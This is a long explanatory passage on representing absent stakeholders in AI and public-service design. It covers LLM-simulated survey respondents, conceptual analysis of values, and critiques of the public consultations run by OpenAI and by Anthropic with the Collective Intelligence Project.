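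Participants who role-play an absent party are the least qualified to represent it. Wang and colleagues point to studies in which researchers blindfolded sighted people instead of asking blind people. Someone who has worn a blindfold for an hour knows what it's like to lose their sight suddenly, which is very different from having lived without it for years. Role-play is still useful for helping a group notice that someone is absent. A participant who plays a future claimant may think of a good question, but organisers shouldn't record their answer as a future claimant's view.

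### Language models as stand-ins

Language models can also play absent people, and much faster. A researcher gives a model a description of a person, such as their age, race and job, and tells it to answer a survey as that person would. Repeating this with many descriptions produces a "silicon sample". A "digital twin" is a simulation of one real person, usually based on answers they have already given.

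*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the best results. Bafna and colleagues built a simulated twin of each of the 1,271 people who had answered a 2025 survey of the Baltimore area, using the person's profile and answers to 258 questions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then answered 22 questions that were new in 2026. Bafna and colleagues registered its predictions before the new survey began, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers of the 1,161 residents who took it.

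The model was good at predicting which questions would get high average answers and which would get low ones. The rank correlation between its predictions and the real averages was 0.71 (1 would mean exactly the right order), compared with 0.22 and 0.19 for two simple statistical methods. It also predicted which questions would divide city and county residents almost as well (0.82) as one random half of the real respondents predicted the other half (0.88).

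But individual predictions could be far off. The model predicted that 64% of people had opened a window in the past day, when 37.5% had. The simulated people also agreed with one another more than real residents did, with an average variance of 0.06 compared with 0.10. Bafna and colleagues recommend using the method to choose between draft questions, but would still collect the answers from people.

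Wang and colleagues give two reasons why simulations may go wrong. First, the text a model learns from rarely identifies its author's background. Text that mentions blind people, for example, may well have a sighted author, so the model may learn what others think of the group. Second, training rewards a model for producing the most likely text, which favours typical answers over unusual ones.

To test this, they recruited 3,200 people and compared 16 identities. Members of each group answered questions about politics and about their lives, and outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. Four language models then answered as a member of each group, 100 times per question. The researchers used six measures of similarity to see whether each model's answers were closer to the members' or the outsiders'.

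When asked what it's like to belong to a group, the models gave answers about people with impaired vision that were significantly closer to outsiders' answers than to members' own in 18 of 24 comparisons. The count was 16 for non-binary people and 23 for white people. When GPT-4 gave its views on immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see pictures of the border. The tendency to match outsiders did not appear when the models judged whether a message was toxic, because identity made little difference to those answers.

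The models also understated the variety of opinion within every group. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three. Making the models' output more random increased variety, but GPT-4 began to produce nonsense before its answers matched the range of human opinions.

These models date from 2023, but tests from 2026 still show similar problems. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) reports for the Pew Research Center that digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A companion report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between groups and to make some answers look almost universal.

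Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, found that errors depend on how familiar a question is. Their simulation came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but it was wrong by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Newer models didn't help. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, simulated polls of 14 races had a typical error of 8.3 points in the margin between the two main parties, compared with 6.4 for averages of real polls. (Verasight, which published both reports, sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in these results.)

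Designers can reduce flattening by giving a model more than a list of characteristics. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), simulated people based on real survey answers varied more than those based only on demographics. Research cited in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) also suggests that models describe the range of opinion in a group better than they imitate its members. So asking a model how opinion divides among claimants may work better than having it play 1,000 of them.

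Predictions can also help human proxies. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* interviewed 26 people who had made medical decisions for someone else, and 21 supported using an algorithm to predict what the patient would want. But they wanted to make the decision themselves, and some worried that others would use the predictions to deny expensive care.

### Checking a simulation against the people it replaces

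Suppose the city simulates its 5,000 claimants who know little of the main language, and 95% of the simulated claimants want a staff member to explain each decision. The city can check this result directly only by asking real members of the group. A random sample of 59 would have a margin of error of about 12.8 points, so it could just detect an error as large as the worst one that Morris and colleagues found. But those 59 answers would already estimate what the group wants, with the same margin of error, so the city would hardly need the simulation once it had checked it.

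It would be risky for the city to test the simulation on other claimants and assume that it works equally well for this group, because Pew found that the errors differed between groups. It would also be risky to test the simulation on old questions and trust it on new ones, because Morris and colleagues found the largest errors on new questions. Bafna and colleagues had more success with new questions, but they started with 258 real answers from each person they simulated. The city has no comparable data for people it has never interviewed.

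Getting the same result twice doesn't show that a simulation is accurate either. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) summarises a study in which Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr generated 21 simulated datasets with three AI products and compared them with three human samples. The simulations became surprisingly good at reproducing their own earlier results, but not equally good at reproducing people's answers.

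The accuracy of human proxies is also hard to check. Researchers can't ask a patient in a coma whether a relative has judged their wishes correctly, so they compare relatives' predictions with the answers of patients who can still speak, and hope that the results carry over. No comparable group exists for future people, and a model that plays someone from 2150 can draw only on what people have written so far.

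### Claimants who need an interpreter

Unlike a baby or someone in a coma, the 5,000 claimants can say what they think of the fraud checks. If an official simulated them to meet a deadline, the simulation would replace people who could have answered for themselves.

A simulation might correctly predict that these claimants want letters in their own language. It would be less likely to reveal that one woman has a neighbour's son read her letters and is afraid he will tell others how little she earns. And if 60% of the group wanted a phone call from staff while 40% dreaded one, a simulation could hide the 40% by making it look as if everyone wanted the call.

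The city can use a model to test draft questions or prepare topics for interviews. It could also use one to translate, because a translation starts with what the claimant said. A fluent speaker should check the translation.

A human interpreter can also unintentionally become a proxy by summarising a long answer or softening a complaint. A relative who interprets may leave out something embarrassing, and a claimant may be less open if the interpreter works for the benefits office. The city should therefore hire independent interpreters, ask them to translate everything and, with the claimants' permission, have a second interpreter check some of the recordings.

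A few of the 5,000 claimants will be unable to answer even with an interpreter, for example because they have dementia. The city can ask relatives to answer for them, but should report those answers separately: "180 claimants answered through an interpreter, and relatives answered for another six."

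## Using conceptual analysis to find values that participants did not raise

Relatives and interpreters can help only with questions that somebody has thought to ask. Suppose the city has interviewed its caseworkers and some residents who don't claim housing benefit, but hasn't reached any claimants yet. The interviewees want the fraud checks to be accurate and quick and to save money, but none of them mentioned what happens to a claimant during a check.

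Designers can identify some of the values that participants did not raise through conceptual analysis, the same kind of reasoning used to identify passers-by as stakeholders in the window study. Before the interviews, it helps designers decide whom to interview and what to ask. Afterwards, they can compare the answers with what they would expect from each group's situation and look for gaps.

### Planning interviews

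*How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI* (Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues, 2026) is a study of designers who use generative AI to plan new AI products. The researchers analysed the stakeholders before they interviewed anyone. They listed two direct stakeholders (designers and their companies) and two indirect ones (AI developers and people who use the finished products). For each stakeholder they identified one or more values, each with a possible benefit, a possible harm and the tension between them. For example, AI might suggest ideas that a designer had missed, but a designer who relied on it too much might become less creative.

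This analysis helped the researchers write a list of ten values, and they turned the tensions into interview questions. Eighteen designers then each chose one value from the list, spent 20 minutes sketching an AI tool based on it, and answered questions for 45 minutes. The researchers could therefore ask about conflicts that the designers might not have brought up. But they interviewed only designers, so their claims about the other three parties remained inferences. They say they used the analysis as scaffolding, not as data.

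The designers were better at recognising possible harms than at describing what a value would look like in a product, and 16 of the 18 struggled to turn their chosen value into concrete ideas. It's therefore probably easier to start an analysis by asking what could go wrong and to name the value afterwards.

### Lists of values

The quickest technique is to take a published list of values and ask, for each group, whether the system could support or harm each one. This stops designers from forgetting familiar values such as privacy.

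A list of principles contains only what its writers thought of. *AI4People* compares several such lists for AI. Only the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies warns in its list of threats to "solidarity", which includes social insurance and other systems of mutual assistance. A city that used one of the other lists might never ask whether its fraud checks undermine the purpose of housing benefit, so it's worth using more than one list.

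Lists can also steer people's answers. Most of the designers in the study by Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues chose efficiency, although they could have chosen accountability, autonomy, privacy or sustainability. The researchers think this is because designers' AI tools already favour efficiency. That is plausible, but the study had no comparison group of designers who don't use them. One participant gave the more ordinary reason that their studio had tight deadlines and allocated resources poorly.

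A label from a list can also hide what someone means. Another designer chose creativity, tried several times to explain it to ChatGPT, and realised that they actually cared about making unexpected connections between distant ideas.

The city can reduce these problems by asking an open question before showing the list. It should record the two sets of answers separately, since far more people choose privacy from a list than mention it in their own words.

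### Reasoning from a group's position

Designers can also derive values from what a system does to a group:

1. Write down what happens to a member of the group, in order.
2. At each point, ask what could harm them and what they would need to prevent it.
3. Name the value, and write down the facts that the inference depends on.

The city's system will sometimes select an honest application for a check. The claimant then needs a way to contest the decision. To do that, they need an understandable notice of what the city suspects and which documents to send. Their housing benefit may also stop during the check while their rent is still due. A claimant without savings could run out of money or lose their home, so they need protection from destitution during that time. None of the people the city interviewed had mentioned any of these three values.

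Each inference depends on facts the city can check, such as whether payments stop and for how long. Designers can also test an inference with a thought experiment, as Ajmani and colleagues did with the definition of a stakeholder. For example, a claimant with a year's rent in the bank probably wouldn't need protection from destitution, but she would still need a notice she could understand. The city should therefore find out how many claimants have savings.

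It also helps to ask what an activity achieves besides its official purpose. Aizenberg and van den Hoven describe research on robots that lift patients out of bed. A robot may do this safely, but a nurse also builds a relationship with the patient while lifting them, and the patient may then be more honest about their symptoms. Similarly, if the city replaces a caseworker's phone call with an automatic letter, claimants lose a chance to explain a mistake. Caseworkers may not mention this in interviews because they don't think of conversation as part of checking for fraud.

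Conceptual analysis works best for practical harms. Anyone can work out that a tenant who pays rent late could lose their home, but it's much harder to work out what embarrasses people or whom they distrust.

### Questions from moral theories

Different moral theories draw attention to different things, so designers can use each of them as a source of questions. Bednar and Spiekermann (2023), in *The Power of Ethics*, tested this with 71 master's students in information systems. After about six hours of lectures, the students drew up a product roadmap, a common business plan that lists a product's future features based on technology, competitors and customers' needs. The same students then had six hours of teaching on three moral theories and answered a question based on each:

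- **Utilitarianism** judges actions by how much good or harm they do overall. What benefits and harms could the product bring to each stakeholder?
- **Virtue ethics** is about good character. How could the product change people's character in the long term?
- **Deontology** is about duties and principles. Which principles that you think everyone should follow could the product undermine or support?

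Twelve students analysed an app for bicycle couriers, and 24 analysed a smart teddy bear. The other 35 worked in 18 teams on a system that connects patients with doctors online. Bednar and Spiekermann counted an idea in the second task only if the same student or team hadn't already had it in the first.

| Average per student or team | Product roadmap | Added by the moral questions |
|---|---|---|
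| Stakeholder groups | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| Harmful effects | 0 | 10.0 |
| Ideas related to a value | 5.4 | 17.8 |

None of the roadmaps mentioned a harmful effect, but when students used the moral questions, they thought of exhausted couriers and of children who become less creative because they always play with a digital toy. Technical values such as ease of use made up 62% of the value ideas in the roadmaps but only 5% of those from the moral questions. Values that concern individuals, such as free time, rose from 19% to 51%.

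These differences are very large, but the moral theories may not explain all of them. Everyone did the roadmap first, so they knew the product better by the second task. The utilitarian task also included a direct question about harms, which the roadmap task did not. It would be fairer to compare the results with those of another group given the same amount of time and simply asked, "Whom could this harm, and how?" Bednar and Spiekermann also counted ideas without asking couriers, children or patients whether they agreed with those ideas.

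The utilitarian question produced the most value ideas, averaging 9.3, compared with 5.9 for virtue ethics and 2.5 for deontology. This is partly because it came first and repeated ideas didn't count. The other two questions led to rarer ideas, which may make them more useful for finding values that interviews missed.

In the city's case, a virtue ethicist might ask whether constant alerts would make caseworkers suspicious of everyone. A deontologist might ask whether officials would accept a rule that stopped their own salaries whenever software flagged them. Most officials would probably want a warning and a chance to reply first, two of the needs the city inferred for claimants.

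### Human rights as a minimum

Aizenberg and van den Hoven start from four values in the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union: dignity, freedom, equality and solidarity. Stakeholders then work out what these require of a particular system, using the hierarchy of values, norms and design requirements described earlier.

"Dignity" is too vague to guide a design, so the analysis uses three ways of violating it from the philosopher Moshe Halbertal. The first is humiliation, which includes making someone helpless, as when a claimant can't find out why the payments stopped. The second is treating a person as exchangeable and merely a means to an end. The city would do this if it delayed some people's rent only to collect training data for its software. The third is refusing to acknowledge what a person can contribute, which might apply to caseworkers if the city ignored their experience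 and made them follow the software.

The Charter also recognises a right to social and housing assistance for people who lack sufficient resources. Designers in the European Union could therefore infer, without interviewing anyone, that claimants need protection from destitution.

An advantage of starting from rights is that they don't depend on how many people ask for them. Even if only 3% of claimants ever needed to contest a decision, they would still have a right to a fair hearing. Designers can therefore treat rights as a minimum that a consultation may add to but not reduce.

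The minimum leaves many questions unanswered, such as whether a two-week delay is acceptable. Aizenberg and van den Hoven also acknowledge that people in other cultures and political systems may choose different values. They treat rights as moral values, which can require more than the law does, so the city would still need a lawyer to identify its legal obligations.

### Choosing a rule without knowing one's own position

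The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* explains that these people don't know their own social status, race, gender, wealth or abilities, so they can't choose principles that favour themselves. Rawls thought they would give priority to the worst-off, while the economist John Harsanyi thought they would choose whatever produced the most benefit overall.

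Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, tested this in five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a bonus payment. The other three members were bots, though most participants believed they were people. Some fields had many more trees than others. An AI assistant would also harvest trees, and the participant chose one of two principles for it: collect as many trees as possible, which helped the people with the best fields, or collect trees for the most disadvantaged. Some participants, selected at random, learned which field they had before they chose a principle, and the rest learned afterwards.

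| Study | Participants | What was different | Effect of the veil on the odds of choosing to help the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | Multiplied by 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger sample | Multiplied by 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Live video game | Multiplied by 2.2 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | Multiplied by 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Charts only, with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant effect |

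The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 40% of people would choose to help the worst-off anyway, multiplying the odds by 2.6 raises this to 63%. The estimates from the smaller studies are very uncertain. In study 1, for example, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2.7 to 37.6.

People who chose behind the veil were also more likely to stick to their choice. After the harvest, participants got a new field and chose again, this time knowing which field it was. In study 2, some people who had chosen to help the worst-off would now lose by making that choice again. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil did so anyway, compared with 30% of the others.

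Weidinger and colleagues think this is because the veil makes people think about fairness. In study 1, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice predicted that choice much better than their attitude to risk did. But they explained their choice after making it, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made for another reason.

The city could use this technique by asking caseworkers and taxpayers which rule they would want if they might turn out to be anyone in the city, including a claimant with no savings. This might make them more willing to protect claimants, but it wouldn't necessarily reveal a new value. Participants in the experiment could choose only between two principles that the researchers had written, and the veil had no clear effect without the descriptions. People behind a veil also need to know what life is like in each position, and hiding their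 own position doesn't teach them what a claimant's life is like.

### The city's table of groups and values

The city can put its results in a table that shows where each entry came from. Suppose it has now interviewed 12 claimants through an advice centre, but none who know little of the main language. It uses four marks:

- **Reported:** members of the group raised the value themselves.
- **Inferred:** analysts think it matters to the group, but no member has said so.
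- **Confirmed:** analysts inferred it first, and members of the group later said it matters to them.
- **Unknown:** there is no evidence either way.

| Value | Caseworkers | Other residents | Claimants | Claimants with little of the main language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Reported | Reported | Confirmed | Inferred |
| Savings | Unknown | Reported | Unknown | Unknown |
| Speed | Reported | Unknown | Confirmed | Inferred |
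| Ability to contest a decision | Unknown | Unknown | Confirmed, in a different form | Inferred |
| Understandable notice | Unknown | Unknown | Confirmed | Inferred |
| Protection from destitution during a check | Unknown | Unknown | Confirmed | Inferred |
| No contact with the landlord | Unknown | Unknown | Reported | Inferred |

The analysts were right that claimants need a way to challenge the system, but they had imagined a formal appeal. The claimants said they would be afraid to appeal against the office that pays their rent. They wanted a chance to correct mistakes before the payments stopped.

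The analysts had also missed a concern that several claimants shared. The city confirms rents by writing to landlords, and these claimants were afraid that a landlord who heard about a fraud check would not renew the lease. The analysts could have discovered this by following the paperwork, but they hadn't considered that the letter could harm anyone.

Almost everyone will say yes if the city asks, "Do you want a notice you can understand?" To confirm a value, it's better to begin with "What would you need if this happened to you?" and then ask people to choose, for example between a clearer notice and a faster check.

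### What analysis can replace

Designers can partly make up for missing interviews by using careful analysis to find possible values, as the table shows. They can also find conflicts between values and sometimes show that a conflict is smaller than it looks.

Paying claimants during a check seems to conflict with saving money, for example. Suppose the city checks 2,000 claimants a year, each check takes six weeks, and the benefit is €150 a week. Paying everyone during the checks costs

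2,000 × 6 × €150 = €1.8 million.

Payments during a check would cost €1.8 million, but if 90% of these claimants are honest, the city owes them their share anyway. The city would lose at most the €180,000 that goes to the other 10%. Residents who oppose the payments because of the €1.8 million cost might accept them at a tenth of that. The city could work this out without interviewing anyone, though it would need reliable figures.

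But the calculation doesn't show whether claimants want the payments. Most might want them because they have no savings, but others might prefer to wait because they would have to repay the money if the city decided against them. Analysts can think of both reasons, but they can't tell whether 10% or 60% of claimants would rather wait, or whether claimants would give up a clearer notice to get the payments.

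*False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024) reports a survey of 739 people in the United Kingdom, 47% of whom claimed welfare benefits, about letting AI decide on benefits if this made decisions faster but less accurate. Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to accept this. Participants also predicted how the other group would answer. Claimants predicted non-claimants' answers well, but non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by an average of 4.2 points.

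An average error of 4.2 points is fairly small, and a rough guess may be good enough when opinion is very one-sided. But asking more non-claimants wouldn't remove the error, because the sample would still be biased. The researchers also found no credible evidence that non-claimants predicted better if they knew claimants, had received other benefits or expected to claim soon. The city therefore can't assume that an analyst with a friend on housing benefit will guess correctly.

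### Blind spots and authority

Analysts can miss values too. The students in the experiment by Bednar and Spiekermann came from many countries, but they all studied the same subject. Their roadmaps contained no environmental values, and only about 1% of the value ideas from the moral questions were environmental, even though one product was a bicycle delivery service. Analysts can also disregard problems they find. In her dissertation, Bednar reports that participants remained optimistic about the technology they had analysed and largely ignored the critical arguments they had written.

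AI tools can make blind spots harder to notice. One designer interviewed by Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues accepted a list of AI suggestions because they seemed sound and fitted the chosen value. Only later did the designer realise that the list had given them a false sense of having explored everything.

Using several techniques and analysts with different backgrounds will help, because each is likely to miss different things. Former claimants would be especially useful analysts for the city. To stop people from ignoring their own warnings, the city could require a written response to every harm on the list, even if only to say that it will do nothing.

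Another objection is that analysts have no authority to speak for claimants and may impose a protection that claimants don't want. This is a good reason not to count an inferred value as a claimant's vote or present it as something claimants said. But leaving inferred values out would also be a decision about claimants, and probably a worse one. An analyst who labels a value "inferred" at least shows where it came from, whereas readers can easily mistake simulated respondents' answers for evidence of what people said.

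How far the city should act on an inference depends on what happens if the inference is wrong. If claimants turn out not to need a clearer letter, the city has wasted only a little time, so it can improve the letter now and ask claimants about it later. It should be more careful with measures that could hurt the people they are meant to protect, such as payments that some claimants would have to return.

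### Moral judgement after the answers are in

Even if the city interviews everyone on its list and fills every cell with "reported" or "confirmed", it will still have to decide what to do when the values conflict. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue that collecting and combining people's views can't replace moral reasoning, and only moves the moral choices to another place, where they may be harder to see.

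They agree with Seth Baum that someone must decide who counts, how to measure views and how to combine them. They add that a system must also weigh the considerations that bear on each option. Their example is a moderation system deciding whether to remove the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child fleeing an attack in the Vietnam War. Removing it protects children's dignity and avoids exposing the child, but denies the public access to a historical document.

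In a simplified scoring, removing the picture has one point in its favour and leaving it up has two. If the rule requires at least two favourable points, only leaving it up is acceptable. If the rule excludes any option with a serious drawback, neither is acceptable, because both have one. People could therefore agree on all the considerations and still get different results by applying different rules.

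Baum and Slavkovik also consider designers who are unsure which moral view is right. One approach is to score each option under every view and weight the scores by how confident the designers are in each:

value of an option = sum of (confidence in a view × the option's score under that view).

Suppose the city is torn between saving as much money as possible and protecting the worst-off, and gives these invented scores:

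| Option | Saving money | Protecting the worst-off | Result with 60% confidence in saving money | Result with 80% confidence in saving money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop payments during a check | 5 | −10 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| Continue payments | −1 | 5 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The city should continue the payments if confidence in the first view is 60%, but stop them if it is 80%. A survey could show that 80% of residents hold the first view, but that doesn't mean the view has an 80% chance of being right. Someone has to make a moral judgement about whether to treat the two percentages as equal.

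Letting residents vote on the weighing rule would lead to the same regress as letting them vote on who may vote. Baum and Slavkovik want designers to state their moral assumptions openly so that others can challenge and revise them. They don't conclude that designers should stop consulting people.

They also point out, following the economist Amartya Sen, that some decisions should belong to individuals. For instance, the city could let each claimant choose whether to receive payments during a check and risk having to repay them. The city would then no longer need to know what most claimants prefer, but it would still have to decide whether to offer the choice and explain it in a language each claimant can read.

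## Judging a finished exercise: two public consultations by AI companies

A councillor who reads the results of the city's consultation may learn only that 44% of adults want a member of staff to explain each decision. To judge that figure, she needs to know whom the city asked, whom it missed and what it did with the answers. Some AI companies now publish consultations on how their models should behave, and readers of those consultations need the same information.

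### Nine checks

| Check | What the city should publish |
|---|---|
| Stated population | "All 500,000 adults in the city", not "the public" |
| Reasons for exclusions | Why people under 18, for example, could not take part |
| Sampling frame | The address list or benefit records from which it invited people |
| Losses | How many people it invited, and how many agreed, passed any screening and finished |
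| Weighting | The characteristics it used, and the results with and without weights |
| Choice of questions | Who wrote the questions, and whether participants could add their own |
| Aggregation rule | How it combined the answers, and whether it chose the rule before seeing them |
| Known missing groups | "No claimants who know little of the main language answered" |
| Adoption | Who decided what to change, what they rejected and why |

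If the city leaves one of these out, readers can't check that part for themselves, though the omission doesn't prove anything went wrong. The number of checks passed also doesn't measure how good a consultation is. A consultation could pass eight of them and still be useless to some claimants because nobody asked about letters they can't read.

### OpenAI's collective alignment study

In August 2025, OpenAI published a study that compared people's views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices, without reading the Model Spec. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and OpenAI looked for places where its rankings differed from the participants'.

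| Check | OpenAI's study |
|---|---|
| Stated population | People "worldwide": about 1,000 took part, in 19 countries |
| Reasons for exclusions | Participants had to be able to read English; OpenAI gives no reason |
| Sampling frame and losses | OpenAI gives no details |
| Weighting | OpenAI mentions none |
| Choice of questions | OpenAI chose the prompts, and AI models wrote the answers |
| Aggregation rule | Proposals came from preferences that participants shared |
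| Known missing groups | OpenAI acknowledges a small sample and bias from the English requirement |
| Adoption | OpenAI reviewed every proposed change internally |

About a third of the participants lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population, so Americans were overrepresented about eightfold. Weighting could correct this imbalance, but it couldn't represent countries where OpenAI recruited nobody.

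Participants could explain their choices in their own language, but they had to read the prompts and answers in English. Those in Japan or Chile therefore read English well and probably had more education than most people in their countries. OpenAI could have translated the prompts, though it would also have had to check the translations.

OpenAI based the prompts on parts of the Model Spec that people might reasonably disagree about, such as fairness and empathy. Participants could therefore show that they disliked a rule, but it was harder to show that one was missing. For example, someone whose main worry about AI is losing their job can't express that worry by ranking four answers to a question about politics.

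On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. If this figure counts pairs of answers, guessing would score 50%. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements mostly concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% measures agreement with one model's reading of the rules. OpenAI points out that this model had already been trained on data about human preferences, so it may have ranked answers as people would even where the Model Spec was vague. The average also depends on the choice of prompts. If people agreed with the model on 90% of honesty comparisons and 60% of political ones, the average would be 80% with twice as many honesty prompts as political ones, and 70% with the reverse.

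OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested changes to the Model Spec and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed, for example that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent.

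OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some and rejecting or postponing others. According to the website LLMBase, participants supported letting models write more political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale political targeting. They also supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed for further research and product development. OpenAI didn't show participants the final proposals, so it can't be sure that they would recognise their views in them. It did publish the data, so other researchers can look for different patterns.

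### What CoVal keeps and leaves out

In January 2026, OpenAI released a dataset of the reasons behind these participants' preferences. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes how participants rated six criteria for each prompt, such as whether the answer should present both sides, on a scale from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). Participants could also write their own criteria, but nobody else rated those.

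The full version of CoVal contains 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, many of which conflict. The short version, CoVal-core, keeps at most four criteria per prompt. The researchers used language models and human review to merge similar criteria and select a compatible set with the highest average ratings.

An invented example shows how this favours dominant views. Suppose 16 people rate the criterion "take a clear position". If 14 give it 6 and the other two give it −8, the average is 4.25. The criterion may well enter the short version, which won't show that two people strongly objected. If nine people instead give it 10 and seven give it −10, the average is only 1.25. A request for statistics will then rank higher if all 16 people rate it 3, although they care much more about whether the model takes a position.

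One of the real prompts is a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In the full version, one criterion requires the model to avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another requires it to include relevant Islamic context. The short version requires a neutral tone, cited economic advantages, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies. It omits the Islamic context, which some readers in Senegal might consider essential to understanding the practice.

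Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives among the participants. They also released the full version, which anyone studying disagreement should use.

### What the follow-up shows about generalisation

Hitzig and colleagues then tested whether the criteria could predict people's preferences for new answers. For 140 of the prompts, they had a language model rewrite the top-ranked answer twice, once to satisfy more of the criteria and once simply to be clearer and more helpful. Of the original participants, 685 returned and ranked the three answers to prompts they had seen before. Another 297 people from 31 countries, all new to the study, also ranked the answers.

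Participants comparing two answers preferred the one with the higher CoVal score a little over 60% of the time, against 50% by chance. The result was similar for returning and new participants. The scores predicted the crowd's combined ranking better, with about 75% of pairs in the right order, probably because combining many people's rankings averages out individual differences.

The criteria therefore have some predictive value for new answers and for people who didn't help write them. This is useful evidence that the method does more than describe its original participants.

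But the newcomers had also chosen to take part in an online study, so they may resemble the original participants more than they resemble people who would never join one. On average, each country had fewer than ten newcomers, too few to reveal national differences. About a third of the original participants didn't return, and they may have had different views from those who did. The test also used only prompts from the original set, so it can't show how well the method works on other subjects.

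All three answers were versions of the crowd's favourite. Someone who wanted a completely different answer could only choose the version they disliked least, so the follow-up was a weak test of whether CoVal represents minorities. The scores could also be worse than chance for some group even with an overall success rate of just over 60%. If they predicted 64% of choices correctly for nine-tenths of people and 30% for the rest, the overall rate would be 60.6%.

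The short version predicted the crowd's combined ranking as well as the full version did. A minority has little influence on that ranking, so this result doesn't show that leaving out minority views is harmless. Hitzig and colleagues say their data can't support strong claims about how people in general would respond.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In an earlier experiment, in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that works on public input into AI, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a "constitution", a list of principles for training an AI model. Anthropic trains models on such lists using a method called Constitutional AI, and its employees had written the existing constitution for its chatbot Claude.

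In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) report that the survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population on age, gender, income and region. It set no quota for race because its system couldn't provide one. Anthropic's blog post of the same name adds that the team had considered recruiting through advertisements, its own contacts or groups such as Black in AI. The team chose a representative US sample as a manageable first step, while acknowledging that this didn't represent the world.

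To take part, people had to say that they had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. The team added this screening because pilot participants had submitted confused or irrelevant statements. Huang and colleagues assumed that it wouldn't bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But 42% had not, and many of those who had heard of it probably hadn't both read about it and discussed it recently. So the sample is better described as Americans who were already interested in AI. In the Public Record survey, people who didn't use AI were more worried about losing jobs to it, so the screening may well have removed some of the most worried people.

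Participants voted on one another's statements on Polis, an online platform for large group discussions, and could add their own after 30 votes. The organisers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them based on ideas in Anthropic's constitution, and participants added 1,127. CIP then removed duplicates and statements that were nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant, which left 275. It also removed some that training couldn't put into practice, such as one that AI should report illegal activity. Removing such statements is reasonable for a list of training rules, but it hides something a participant wanted.

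Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted. Huang and colleagues then scored each statement by its "group-aware consensus":

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees.

If 95% of group A and 60% of group B agree, the score is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. The lowest score that got a statement into the constitution was about 0.72, which requires about 85% agreement in each group if both agree equally. A large opinion group therefore couldn't impose a statement that the other group disliked.

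This rule protects opinion groups, which differ from groups of people who share a trait such as a disability. Suppose disabled people make up 5% of each opinion group and all reject a statement that 95% of everyone else accepts. Agreement in each opinion group is 0.95 × 95%, or about 90%, and the score is 0.81, so the statement passes easily. Huang and colleagues chose not to analyse votes by demographic group, partly to protect privacy, so they couldn't have noticed such a case.

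They set the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 separate ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. This made the two easier to compare and the training more likely to work, but the number of ideas in Anthropic's constitution then determined how much agreement a public rule needed to be included.

About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. Anthropic's constitution had four principles about avoiding harm or offence to people from non-Western or less wealthy societies, and one of the organisers' starting statements was that AI should respect non-Western perspectives. None of the 75 principles in the public constitution mentions these societies. The participants all lived in the United States, so most of the people Anthropic's four principles were meant to protect had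 no vote.

Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution. The model with the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including age and disability, and did about as well in language and maths. CIP called this a success. The training was otherwise identical, so the difference must come from the constitutions. But these differed in style as well as content, since the public's rules more often described good behaviour than bad. The team didn't train a model on rules from another sample, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the choice of participants reduced the bias.

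The public constitution also made the model's answers to political survey questions slightly less like Americans' answers. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion. Participants had asked for impartiality, so a model can do what they asked without answering the questions as they would.

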